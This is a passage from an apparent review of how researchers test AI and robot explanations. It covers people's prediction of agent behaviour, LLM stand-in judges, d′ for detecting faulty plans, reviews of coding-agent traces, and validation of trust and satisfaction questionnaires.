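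Jha and colleagues report no significant difference between people and ROTE at predicting these scripted agents, either for the next move (*p* = .31) or for several moves ahead (*p* = .17). When predicting several moves ahead, ROTE got about 52% right, while choosing at random from the six possible actions would get 17%. People must therefore have done far better than guessing, though a non-significant difference doesn't prove that they also scored 52%. The comparison also isn't exact, because ROTE had to predict further ahead and did not see the three earlier runs.

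In a separate test, 25 people predicted the moves of human players who had acted out the scripts. Their predictions were much better than ROTE's when the player was moving pink blocks to a corner or patrolling the grid clockwise. ROTE was better at predicting some repetitive patterns, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down. People may predict well once they recognise a purpose. If so, explanations may help more when an agent follows a routine with no obvious purpose, or when it pursues a familiar goal in an unfamiliar way, as the office robot does when it takes the long corridor.

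### Predicting a language model's answer to a changed question

A grid-world agent picks from a handful of actions, but a language model can produce any text at all, and nobody could be expected to predict a whole paragraph word for word. Its explanation also tends to contain its answer, which would make a question about the same answer trivial. Researchers therefore use counterfactual prediction, in this form:

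1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers change the question and record the model's new answer, which they keep hidden.
3. Participants see the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and predict the new answer.
4. They predict again with the model's explanation in view, and the researchers compare the two scores.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, avoided the problem of scoring free text by using only yes/no questions. In one example, GPT-4 had answered that you could not replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. It explained that Oscars have a different shape and weight, and that using them would probably damage them and disrupt the game. In the changed version of the question, the Oscars have been modified to match the size, shape and weight of standard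 pins. This removes one of GPT-4's reasons but leaves the risk of damage, so even a careful reader of the explanation can't be sure what GPT-4 will answer.

In the human trial, 28 student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers. The researchers changed the questions in seven ways. In three, language models wrote follow-up questions freely. In the other four, the researchers made a specific kind of edit, such as replacing "all birds" with "some birds".

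| How the question changed | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added a relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Made a quantity or similar word stronger or weaker | 82% | 84% |
| Changed a premise, as with the Oscars | 36% | 40% |
| Follow-up written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Follow-up written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
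| Follow-up written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with explanations. With 100 questions of each type, that is about 14 more right answers out of 700. The difference could easily be chance, and Hong and Roth give no significance test. Participants also made the predictions with explanations second, so practice may account for part of the gain. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

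The way the researchers changed the question affected participants' accuracy far more than the explanation did. Participants did worse than chance when the premise changed, so they must have had a mistaken idea of how GPT-4 handles such questions, and the explanations barely corrected it.

Participants' comments help explain the mixed results. Explanations helped when GPT-4 stated a criterion that also applied to the changed question. But one person read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as a case where a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

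### Do stand-in judges predict as people do?

Human trials are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a second language model make the predictions instead. Hong and Roth used GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1 to predict the answers of three models. Explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and GPT-4.1's by about 15, compared with two points for people.

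Part of this difference comes from the rules. The judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose yes or no. An explanation could therefore raise a judge's score just by making it more willing to answer. On the follow-up questions that GPT-4 wrote about its own answers, with step-by-step reasoning as the explanation, GPT-4.1's results were:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
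|---|---|---|
| Share of questions it answered | 77% | 92% |
| Right, out of all questions | 66% | 81% |
| Right, out of the questions it answered | 86% | 88% |

With explanations, the judge's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose by only two points, compared with an apparent overall gain of 15. If the judge had flipped a coin whenever it declined to answer, its overall score would have risen seven points, from about 78% to 85%.

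The judges also disagreed with people about individual answers. GPT-3.5 gave the same yes/no prediction as the human participants 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. Random answers would match about half the time. GPT-4.1 matched people about 57% of the time in both conditions, averaged over the seven kinds of question, so a stronger judge is not necessarily a better substitute for a person.

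GPT-3.5 and people disagreed most clearly on questions with changed premises, where their answers matched only 35% of the time without explanations and 30% with them. On a larger set of such questions, GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4 correctly more than 80% of the time when it gave an answer, whereas people were correct 36% to 40% of the time. A language model can therefore predict another model well from an explanation that doesn't let people do the same, possibly because language models share tendencies that people don't have or expect.

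There is little sign that GPT-4.1 ranks explanations or questions in the same order as people, which could make it a useful judge even if it disagrees with them on single questions. People gained most from explanations when the changed question contained an added fact, while GPT-4.1 gained least on those questions because it already did well without explanations. However, people's gains on different kinds of question differ too little to rank with confidence.

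### Reasoning, justifications and highlighted text

Besides having a language model write its own explanation, researchers can alter parts of the input to see which ones change the output, then report the parts that mattered most. This is called feature attribution. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a later study by Hong and Roth, compares the two approaches using 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages. The second question in each pair is just another question about the same passage, which is a looser counterfactual than changing one detail.

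The answers were free text, and the researchers scored the predictions in two ways. Exact match gives credit only if the prediction is the same as the model's answer, apart from minor differences in form. The F1 score gives partial credit for shared words. If the model's answer is "El Temür" and the prediction is "Temür", all the predicted words are right (precision 1), but only half of the answer's words appear in the prediction (recall 0.5). F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67, while exact match is 0.

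Another language model, GPT-5-mini, made all the predictions. These are the changes in exact match, in percentage points, that it gained from each kind of explanation:

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| The most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| The most influential sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
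| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| The most influential words alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

A stiff template that quoted the most influential sentence helped people predict the agent's behavior better than a smoother version written by a language model. Single words were almost useless without their context.

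Step-by-step reasoning helped the judge most, sometimes by showing how the model handled a false assumption. In one case, the model wrote that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The judge correctly predicted from this reasoning that the model would give no answer, but without it predicted that the model would say the Eastern office was founded in 1890.

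Much of this benefit was not specific to Llama, though. When the judge used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, it still gained 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers. The reasoning apparently helped mostly because it contained information about the passage that was useful for predicting any model's answer. The remaining gap suggests that it also contained information specific to Llama. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports this. In that study, a separate predictor model used models' self-explanations to predict their answers to related cases, such as those of different heart patients. The explanations helped for every model tested, and the researchers conclude that they reveal information about a model that an outside observer could not supply.

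The advantage of step-by-step reasoning conflicts with Hong and Roth's earlier results. With yes/no questions, their judges gained slightly more from justifications written after the answer than from step-by-step reasoning (31.5 points against 30.2 for the weaker judge, and 15.6 against 14.9 for the stronger one). Several differences between the studies could explain this. The later study used smaller models and free-text answers, and both questions were about the same passage, so reasoning about one could easily help with the other. Nobody has yet tested these differences separately.

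The result for influential sentences also depends on the method. As a second check, the researchers trained a small model to imitate each of the three models, with or without their explanations. Step-by-step reasoning consistently helped the small models too. With the attribution templates, however, the small models' gains had little or no relation to the judge's, and in some cases the relation was negative. Because *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* includes no human trial, the ranking in the table can't be assumed to hold for people, especially given the weak agreement in the earlier study.

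### Where the results agree and where they conflict

People predicted best when an explanation gave them a fact or rule that they could apply directly to the next case. In MiniGrid this was which shape was dangerous, in the warehouse it was the robot's goal, and in the trial with GPT-4 it was a criterion that also applied to the changed question. How useful an explanation appears therefore depends heavily on how similar the test cases are to the explained ones. For example, an explanation that identifies a blue square as dangerous prepares people well for another room with blue squares, but may not help them in a room without any.

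The size of the benefit varies widely. After correction for guessing, the share of people in MiniGrid who got both predictions right rose from 0.40 without an explanation to 0.81 with an experiential one. Accuracy in the GPT-4 trial rose from 0.23 to 0.27. In the Four Towers and tic-tac-toe experiments, researchers found little or no benefit from any explanation, and in the Ms. Pac-Man study, people performed far above chance with only one of the four types. MiniGrid had one hidden fact and two possible routes. People can be wrong about a strategy game or a general-purpose language model in many more ways, and a short explanation of one decision addresses only a few of them.

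The human trials also give conflicting evidence on whether people's impressions can replace a prediction test. In MiniGrid, the explanation that people found easiest to understand also helped them predict best. In the GPT-4 trial, explanations raised confidence by more than a full point on a five-point scale, but accuracy hardly changed.

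## Can people tell a sound plan from a faulty one?

Someone who knows the office robot well might correctly predict that it will drive into the broom cupboard, without noticing that this is a mistake. People who supervise an agent need to notice. They have to decide whether a plan will work and whether it is the plan they want, and if something is wrong they have to find it. Researchers study this with error-finding tasks, which take three main forms:

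- Judging whether a plan is valid or optimal. Will this route get the robot to the desk, and does any other route cost less?
- Judging whether a plan fits a stated preference. Is this the best route for a person who values each second of travel time at $1?
- Locating a planted error. The researchers put a fault into the plan, such as a turn into a locked stairwell, and people have to point to it.

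### Hits, false alarms and *d′*

The hit rate is the share of faulty plans that people call faulty, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound plans that they call faulty. A study has to report both, because a person who calls every plan faulty gets a perfect hit rate without distinguishing faulty plans from sound ones.

The sensitivity index, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two:

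*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. The index is based on a simple model in which every plan looks suspicious to some degree and faulty plans look more suspicious on average, though the two groups overlap. A person calls a plan faulty when it looks more suspicious than some threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both hits and false alarms. *d′* is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations, so it does not depend on the threshold. A *d′* of 0 means that the person can't tell sound plans from faulty ones.

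Suppose researchers add an explanation to the office robot's plans and get these invented results:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 40% |
| *z*(hit rate) | 0 | 0.52 |
| *z*(false-alarm rate) | −0.84 | −0.25 |
| *d′* | 0.84 | 0.78 |

With this explanation, people reject twice as many sound plans as before, and *d′* falls slightly. The explanation has made them more suspicious but no better at telling sound plans from faulty ones. Reporting only hits would make it look like a success.

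Overall accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on how many of the plans in the test are faulty. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, accuracy would be:

| Share of plans that are faulty | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 61% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 90% | 53% | 69% |

The researchers choose this share, so their choice alone could make the explanation look harmful, useless or helpful.

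*d′* has limits too. It requires a test with both sound and faulty plans, and it assumes that people's suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for each kind. It also becomes infinite if people catch every error or never raise a false alarm, so researchers have to adjust such scores. If people only answer "sound" or "faulty", someone who rejects a faulty plan for a bad reason still scores a hit. Asking people to locate the error avoids this.

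### Is the robot's plan the best one?

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people can recognise an optimal plan in a mock search-and-rescue mission. A robot moves through a damaged building while a human commander directs it from outside. The commander's map was made before the damage, so it doesn't show the rubble that now blocks some passages or the new openings. The shortest route on the robot's map may therefore look needlessly long on the commander's.

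Model reconciliation means explaining a plan by correcting the person's model of the situation, which here is the map. The explanation is complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. If *M* is the commander's model, *E* the set of corrections and π the robot's plan, this condition is

cost of π in (*M* + *E*) = lowest cost of any plan in (*M* + *E*).

Several sets of corrections can meet the condition. Suppose the two maps differ in three places. Rubble blocks a short passage that the commander thinks is open, a doorway on the robot's route is clear although the commander thinks it is blocked, and a staircase in another wing has collapsed. The robot could then give three kinds of explanation:

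- A model patch lists all three differences. It is complete, but the staircase has nothing to do with the plan.
- A plan patch lists only the differences that affect actions in the plan, so it mentions only the doorway. The commander learns that the route will work, but still thinks the short passage would be quicker.
- A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal. It mentions the doorway and the short passage.

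In a first experiment, people wrote such explanations themselves by marking up a teammate's map. Twelve people who had to show that a plan was correct and optimal mostly marked every difference. Ten others, who also had to use as little information as possible, mostly wrote minimally complete explanations.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander on 12 maps. They saw the robot's route drawn on their own map and could ask for an explanation, which appeared as corrections to the map. They then said whether the plan was optimal or merely workable, or passed to the next map. The points were as follows:

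| What the player did | Points |
|---|---|
| Judged the plan correctly | +50 |
| Judged it incorrectly | −20 |
| Asked for an explanation | −5 |
| Passed | 0 |
| Accepted a plan that could not be carried out | −400 |

A player who guessed between the two answers would score 15 points on average, so the only reason to pass was to avoid the large penalty. An explanation was worth buying if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than about seven percentage points (5 ÷ 70). A player who bought an explanation for every map and always answered correctly would finish with 12 × 45 = 540 points, exactly enough for the largest bonus, $10.

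No player could have incurred the 400-point penalty, because the data contained no invalid plans. The researchers announced the penalty to stop people from gambling on plans they didn't understand. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would notice an impossible plan, even though the players had good reason to look for one.

Chakraborti and colleagues report that people overwhelmingly chose correctly. However, they give accuracy only for players who had asked for an explanation, which leaves out those who felt sure without one, and they had no comparison group without access to explanations. The result therefore doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

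The scoring also makes the result hard to interpret. After a complete explanation, the right answer was always "optimal", so a player who just believed the robot would have been right every time. After a plan patch, the right answer on four or five of the maps (the paper gives both figures) was "merely workable", because the explanation was not enough to prove the plan optimal. The robot's plan was optimal on its own map in those cases too, but the researchers scored whether people drew the conclusion that the explanation supported. People mostly did so on these maps as well, which is evidence that they weren't just agreeing with the robot, but not that they could spot a poor plan.

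Recognising an optimal route seems to be hard even with the right map. When the robot's plan was already optimal on the player's own map, players still paid for an explanation about a third of the time. The comparison behind this figure covers 447 plans by the paper's count, but 27 people with 12 maps each would see only 324, and the reason for the mismatch is unclear.

### Does the plan fit the person's priorities?

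Unlike the rescue experiment, the delivery-robot experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues included plans that were wrong for the person and a group that received no explanations. The researchers recruited 106 people and removed seven who could not work out the total cost of a route or who failed an easy question. The remaining 99 made three judgements each, 297 in total. All of them could therefore work out the total cost of the route the robot proposed, but the control group was not given the costs of the alternatives and had to find them on the map themselves.

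The estimates of how often people were right come from a logistic regression, which adds up effects on the log-odds scale. If *x* is the total, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + *e*^−*x*). The starting value was 0.75, for a typical participant with no explanation and a route that suited the assigned priorities. Explanations added 1.34, and a route that did not suit the priorities subtracted 1.01.

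| Route | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suits the priorities | 0.75, or 68% correct | 0.75 + 1.34 = 2.09, or 89% |
| Does not suit them | 0.75 − 1.01 = −0.26, or 44% | 0.75 + 1.34 − 1.01 = 1.08, or 75% |

Explanations multiplied the odds of being right by 3.8 (*e*^1.34), where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. In the paper's discussion, this becomes "3.8 times more likely to be correct", which overstates the effect. The chance of being right rose by a factor of about 1.3 on suitable routes and 1.7 on unsuitable ones. The effect is clear, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 7.1 for the 3.8 figure.

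These percentages also give a rough *d′*, if rejecting an unsuitable route counts as a hit and rejecting a suitable one counts as a false alarm. Without explanations, the hit rate was 44% and the false-alarm rate 32%, so *d′* was about 0.3. With explanations, the rates were 75% and 11%, and *d′* was about 1.9. Hits rose and false alarms fell, so these people became better at telling suitable routes from unsuitable ones. Some may have done this just by comparing totals, which a real user could also do.

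On a scale from 0 to 4, explanations raised a typical participant's confidence from 2.83 to 3.25, while an unsuitable route lowered it by only 0.01. Sukkerd and colleagues also combined correctness and confidence into a score from −4 to +4, with confident right answers scoring highest and confident wrong answers lowest. On unsuitable routes, the estimated score was 1.48 with explanations and −0.24 without them, slightly below the 0 that participants would have scored by reporting no confidence.

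### Two random actions among thirty

If researchers plant an error in a plan, they can ask people more precisely which step is wrong. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019), people supervised a simulated Mars rover and said whether each of its 30 actions was questionable. Two of the actions were random ones that the researchers had inserted. The researchers had also withheld some facts from the participants, such as that the rover must calibrate its camera before it takes a picture, so a sensible calibration could look like a mistake until an explanation supplied the missing fact. Participants also had three spatial puzzles to keep them busy during the task.

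The main comparison was between giving a minimally complete explanation at the start and giving it in parts as the plan went along. One control group received the explanation in randomly chosen parts. Three other groups, under slightly different rules, received each part when they needed it to make sense of the robot's actions.

Zakershahrak and colleagues report accuracy and the average number of actions that people flagged. The other columns follow from these two if accuracy means the share of the 30 actions that people classified correctly. On that reading, the group that heard everything at the start misclassified 19.6% of the actions, or 5.88 on average. These mistakes are planted actions that people missed plus false alarms. The group flagged 7.26 actions on average, so it found an average of (7.26 + 2 − 5.88) / 2 = 1.69 of the two planted actions, or 85%.

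| When people received the explanation | Accuracy | Actions flagged | Implied hit rate | Implied false-alarm rate | Implied *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 80.4% | 7.3 | 85% | 20% | 1.9 |
| In random parts | 74.6% | 8.8 | 79% | 26% | 1.5 |
| In parts, to make sense of the plan so far | 85.8% | 5.3 | 75% | 13% | 1.8 |
| In parts, to make sense of the next action | 85.2% | 5.3 | 72% | 14% | 1.7 |
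| In parts, to fit any one of the optimal plans | 87.2% | 4.9 | 78% | 12% | 1.9 |

People were significantly more accurate with the three well-timed versions than with the others. Compared with hearing everything at the start, these versions seem to have improved accuracy by leading people to flag fewer actions. People had fewer false alarms but also fewer hits, and the implied *d′* hardly changed. Flagging few actions tends to give high accuracy here because only 2 of the 30 should have been flagged. Someone who flagged nothing would have been right about 28 of them (93%), which is more accurate than any group in the table.

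Zakershahrak and colleagues interpret the smaller number of flags as greater trust in the robot. Fewer false alarms are welcome, since explaining the camera calibration should stop people from objecting to it. But a supervisor who had become more willing to accept everything would produce similar numbers.

The hit rates need particular caution because the researchers used answers to the error-finding test to decide whom to exclude. They recruited 150 people and kept 94, dropping those who "failed to identify the 2 purposely inserted random actions". If that had removed everyone who missed either action, the hit rate would be 100% and the accuracies would be higher than those in the paper, so the rule probably removed only people who missed both. Either rule excludes people for missing errors, and those people should stay in an error-finding study. A separate attention check would have been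 a better filter.

### Prompts that make people question a plan

Many AI assistants now show a plan, a list of proposed steps, before they produce a document. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied whether people notice when such a plan is wrong. They had 214 people review plans for five writing tasks, along with the draft that resulted from each. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, had written the plans and drafts in advance, so everyone saw the same ones.

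| Task | Error planted in the plan |
|---|---|
| Write a short library notice (a warm-up) | None |
| Analyse reviews of a productivity app | A wrong step |
| Write a persuasive essay | None |
| Reorganise the minutes of a council meeting | An essential step left out |
| Summarise a news article | Unnecessary and irrelevant steps |

The researchers tried to make the errors plausible. They also defined a fifth category, steps in the wrong order, but none of the five tasks used it. Each type of error appeared in only one task, so the study can't show whether a missing step is harder to spot than a wrong one. Any difference could instead come from the subject of the task, for example if people found council minutes less interesting than app reviews.

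Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were for use. Most of them then answered a prompt designed to make them think, which psychologists call a cognitive forcing function. One group chose a step of the plan and worked out what the AI must have assumed. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group clicked "Proceed" without answering a prompt. Everyone then rated the plan again and wrote feedback to the AI.

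The researchers used participants' feedback as the test. They compared each comment with the planted error and scored it 1 if the person had recognised the error or correctly found nothing wrong, and 0 otherwise. This is stricter than a yes/no question because a vague complaint about a faulty plan scores 0, but it relies on the coder's judgement of what a comment means. Participants also knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus, so some may have felt they ought to find a problem even in a sound plan.

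Ghosh and colleagues split the wrong answers into overreliance (accepting a faulty plan or draft, a miss) and underreliance (rejecting a sound one, a false alarm). The group that looked for assumptions had the lowest rates of both, as expected if people had become more discerning and not just more suspicious. Its overreliance was significantly lower than that of the what-if group (*p* = .008 after correction for multiple comparisons), and its overall accuracy was significantly higher (*p* = .04). The differences in underreliance could be due to chance.

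Neither prompt differed significantly from the control group on any of these measures. According to the abstract, the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the significant reduction is relative to the what-if prompt. The what-if group had the highest overreliance, so part of the gap may come from the what-if prompt distracting people. A designer deciding whether to add the assumptions prompt to a product needs to know whether it reduces overreliance compared with no prompt, and the raw data don't show whether it does.

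A second analysis in the paper appears to contradict the first. It is a mixed model, which takes into account that each person answered five times and that people differ in things like open-mindedness. Its estimates of accuracy, in Appendix C, run in the opposite order to the raw results:

| Group | People | Rank by raw accuracy | Model's estimate of accuracy | Estimate if the coding is reversed |
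|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | 1st | 33% | 67% |
| Both prompts | 59 | 2nd | 42% | 58% |
| No prompt | 60 | 3rd | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 50 | 4th | 58% | 42% |

Ghosh and colleagues call the two analyses consistent. They would be if the model had counted wrong answers as 1 and right answers as 0, the reverse of what the appendix says. Three other details fit this reversed coding. People did worse on faulty plans in the raw data but better on them in the model. The model also links open-minded thinking to lower accuracy, which would be odd. And the appendix describes the low estimate for the assumptions group as a reduced likelihood of *incorrect* detection.

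If the coding is reversed, the model's odds ratio of 0.45 for the assumptions prompt relative to the control group becomes 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2 in favour of the prompt, with *p* = .002. But the appendix gives *p* = .33 for the same two groups after correction for multiple comparisons. Correcting for six pairs of groups should not raise .002 above about .012, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or belong to another pair. The comparison with the control group remains unsettled until the researchers clarify the coding.

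The abstract's claim that users found the what-if prompt more helpful doesn't match the results either. People rated the assumptions and what-if prompts together significantly higher than either prompt alone, and the difference between the two individual prompts was not significant. In separate interviews with 12 people who had tried each prompt on its own, six preferred the assumptions prompt and four the what-if prompt. Ratings and performance still differed for the combined prompt, which people liked best but which did not significantly reduce their mistakes.

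The interviews also showed that a person can pass this test without studying the plan. Five of the 12 focused on the draft first, four started with the plan, and three used the plan only for reference. Because every error in a plan carried over into its draft, someone who noticed something missing from the draft minutes could report the error and get full credit.

### Finding the mistake in a record of what the agent did

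Once an agent has acted, people can check its trace, a record of its steps. A coding agent's trace might list the files it opened, the commands it ran and its comments along the way. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered ten questions about traces from real coding sessions. With VibeTrace, a visual display of the trace, they were right 95% of the time and took 44.0 seconds per question on average. With the ordinary logs of OpenCode, an existing coding agent, they were right 76% of the time and took 99.7 seconds. The time matters because a display would be much less useful if it helped people find errors only by making them read for twice as long.

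*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they had to read a long list of an agent's actions. Summaries shortened the list but could hide the errors. The researchers then built an interface that shows the task's requirements beside the steps meant to meet them. It raised people's confidence, especially when they were wrong. The researchers suspect that its green check marks contributed, since the interface sometimes ticked a requirement that the agent had not met.

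Participants in the controlled study had a web browser, and many did the task themselves and compared their results with the agent's. This is a sensible way to catch a mistake, but it doesn't require understanding the agent's plan, so a high score in such a study may measure how well people can do the task.

People outside the laboratory may check much less. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who said they oversee coding agents by spot-checking and using rules of thumb, without a full review. Participants in an experiment know they are supposed to look for errors, and usually know that some exist, so they probably catch a larger share of them than people do at work.

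### Explaining why a robot has stopped

Sometimes a failure is obvious, as when a robot stops moving, and the person has to work out what went wrong and what to do about it. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested this with people who had no training in robotics. A simulated robot had to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. When it failed, participants tried to identify the cause and a solution.

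Some participants received no explanation. The others received one of four kinds, here for a case in which another object hides the carton:

| Explanation | What it tells the person |
|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object |
| Failed action and context | It could not find the object because the object is hidden from view |
| Failed action and history | It finished scanning the objects at its location but could not find the right one |
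| Failed action, context and history | It finished scanning but could not find the object because the object is hidden from view |

Explanations with context and history worked best for identifying both causes and solutions. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), an earlier version of the work, had found that context helped people choose the right solution more than naming the failed action alone or giving no explanation. In a second experiment, Das and colleagues trained a model to write explanations with context and history. These helped people as much as the hand-written ones, even in an office that the model had not been trained on.

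The context contains the answer to the first question, because "hidden from view" is the cause, so people could answer correctly just by reading it. The question about the solution is a better test, because people still had to realise that someone should move whatever was in the way. The result is still useful for designers, because explanations that only name the failed action are the easiest for a robot to produce, and they leave out information a helper needs.

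This task also differs from judging a plan because Das and colleagues assume that the plan is sound and that something unexpected interrupts it. Everyone knows that every case is a failure, so false alarms can't occur and *d′* has no meaning. A person who does well at this task might still approve a bad plan.

A study can test both detection and diagnosis if researchers score them separately. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024), which evaluates spoken-style narrations of a robot's experiences, describes a way to do this. People first go through a recording and say when the robot failed. They then see the correct time and explain why it failed, and three robotics experts judge whether each explanation is reasonable. Because people see the correct time before explaining, those who missed the moment of failure can still get credit for understanding its cause.

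### Repairing a plan

Detecting an error matters most if people can then correct it. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 13 people at an industrial research lab plans that could contain various errors and asked them to produce the right final answer. Each plan was a diagram in which boxes stood for subtasks and arrows showed where each result went. A language model had assigned the subtasks to four agents, which specialised in code, mathematics, web search and common sense. One question was how many chapters the *Harry Potter* books have on average.

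Everyone used two systems, with four questions on each. In the simpler system, people could edit boxes and arrows by hand, or comment on the whole plan and have the language model rewrite it. The richer system also let them comment on a selected part and merge or split boxes with the model's help.

The extra tools did not help people reach the right answer. People succeeded in 37 of 52 attempts (71.2%) with the simpler system and 33 of 52 (63.5%) with the richer one, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also gave each final plan up to three points for containing the essential steps, and the averages were 2.90 and 2.81. Almost every plan looked complete, yet about a third of the answers were wrong. Rating the plan's outline would have missed most of these failures, which could come from a bad search result or a wrong number as easily as from a missing step.

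Successful repair is also weak evidence that a person found the error. Someone can ask the model to rewrite the whole plan and hope the new one works, which one participant compared to "rolling a dice". In 169 of the 178 comments that people sent to the model, they told it what to change, and in only nine did they describe what was wrong. People must have diagnosed the fault correctly before writing some of the 169, but the commands alone aren't enough to tell which. To measure understanding, a study would have to ask people to name the fault before they fix it.

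He and colleagues observed that people often checked intermediate results early on but accepted plausible answers later, when they were tired, in a hurry and more trusting of the model's editing tools. The length of the sessions, which ran from 70 to 171 minutes, may partly explain this. An error near the end of a long study is therefore less likely to be found than the same error near the beginning, so researchers should vary the order of the tasks.

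In the same paper, the researchers had three language models write 200 plans each and looked for faults the models had made on their own. These were mostly wrong connections between steps and mismatched inputs and outputs, and many plans had several intertwined faults. A test plan with exactly one planted error in an otherwise correct list of steps is simpler than many of these plans.

Natural errors can also be much rarer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three models, produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the system could not read, while GPT-5-mini produced five faulty plans out of 200. At that rate, 1,000 plans would include 25 faulty ones. Reviewers with the invented hit rate of 70% and false-alarm rate of 40% would catch about 18 of them and wrongly reject 390 sound plans, so about 4% of their objections would be justified. With the lower rates of 50% and 20%, they would catch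 about 12 and wrongly reject 195, so about 6% of their objections would be justified. An explanation that makes people more suspicious might look useful in a laboratory where three in five plans are faulty, but waste a lot of time in an office where nearly all of them are sound.

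## What do questionnaires on satisfaction, trust and understanding record?

Questionnaires about satisfaction, trust and understanding have no right answers, so their value depends partly on how well the researchers wrote and checked the questions.

Most of these questionnaires are rating scales, which are sets of statements, called items, about one topic such as trust. People rate how much they agree with each item, usually choosing from five or seven options, and their score is the average or sum of their ratings.

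### How researchers build a scale

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) describe in *Perceived System Predictability* how they developed a scale to measure how well people feel they can predict a system. They first asked 20 crowdworkers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, and most mentioned predictability without prompting. Another 20 described what it is like to feel able to predict such a system. Their answers suggested two obstacles: a person may not have seen enough of the system's behaviour, or the system may behave partly at random. The researchers wrote 60 items covering both obstacles and the overall feeling of being able to predict, then reduced the list in four steps.

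| Step | What happened | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Six researchers rated each item for relevance and clarity | 40 |
| First interviews | Twenty crowdworkers put each item in their own words and explained their ratings | 16 |
| Second interviews | Five crowdworkers tried the items with new answer options | 12 |
| Trial | 200 people used the items to rate a fictional system | 6 |

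In the first interviews, some people said they felt neutral about an item but had chosen 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, where the midpoint is 4. Schuff and colleagues then labelled every point in words, with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle.

Expert reviews and interviews help to ensure that the items cover the concept and that people read them as intended. Researchers then check whether people answer the items consistently, usually with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. If answers to every item vary by the same amount, it is

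α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between pairs of items. The predictability scale has six items with an average correlation of 0.804, so alpha is 4.824 / 5.02, or about 0.96. Researchers often treat anything above 0.7 as acceptable.

A high alpha is easy to get by asking nearly the same question several times, and people can also be consistently wrong.

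Researchers therefore also need evidence that scores relate to something outside the scale. In the trial, people saw one of five versions of the fictional system, which sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The versions differed in how many examples people saw and how consistently the system behaved. These differences explained about a quarter of the variation in scores, so the scale responded to how predictable the system was. It was less sensitive to small changes, and only six of the ten pairs of versions differed significantly in their scores. In a second study, scores were also somewhat related to how well people predicted a different system.

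### The main scales

Schuff and colleagues note that researchers who collect ratings of explanations typically skip this kind of development. The table lists paraphrased items from the best-known scales, with a typical single question for comparison.

| Questionnaire | Number of items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | 8, later 7 | The explanation is satisfying; it seems complete |
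| Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale | 8 | I am confident that the tool works well; I am wary of it |
| Jian trust scale | 12 | The system is dependable; the system is deceptive |
| System Causability Scale | 10 | I could understand the explanation; it came at the right time |
| Single question on perceived understanding | 1 | How well did you understand this? |

### Is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale valid?

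Hoffman and colleagues conclude that their satisfaction scale is valid. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* applies a different standard and describes the scale as widely used but not psychometrically validated.

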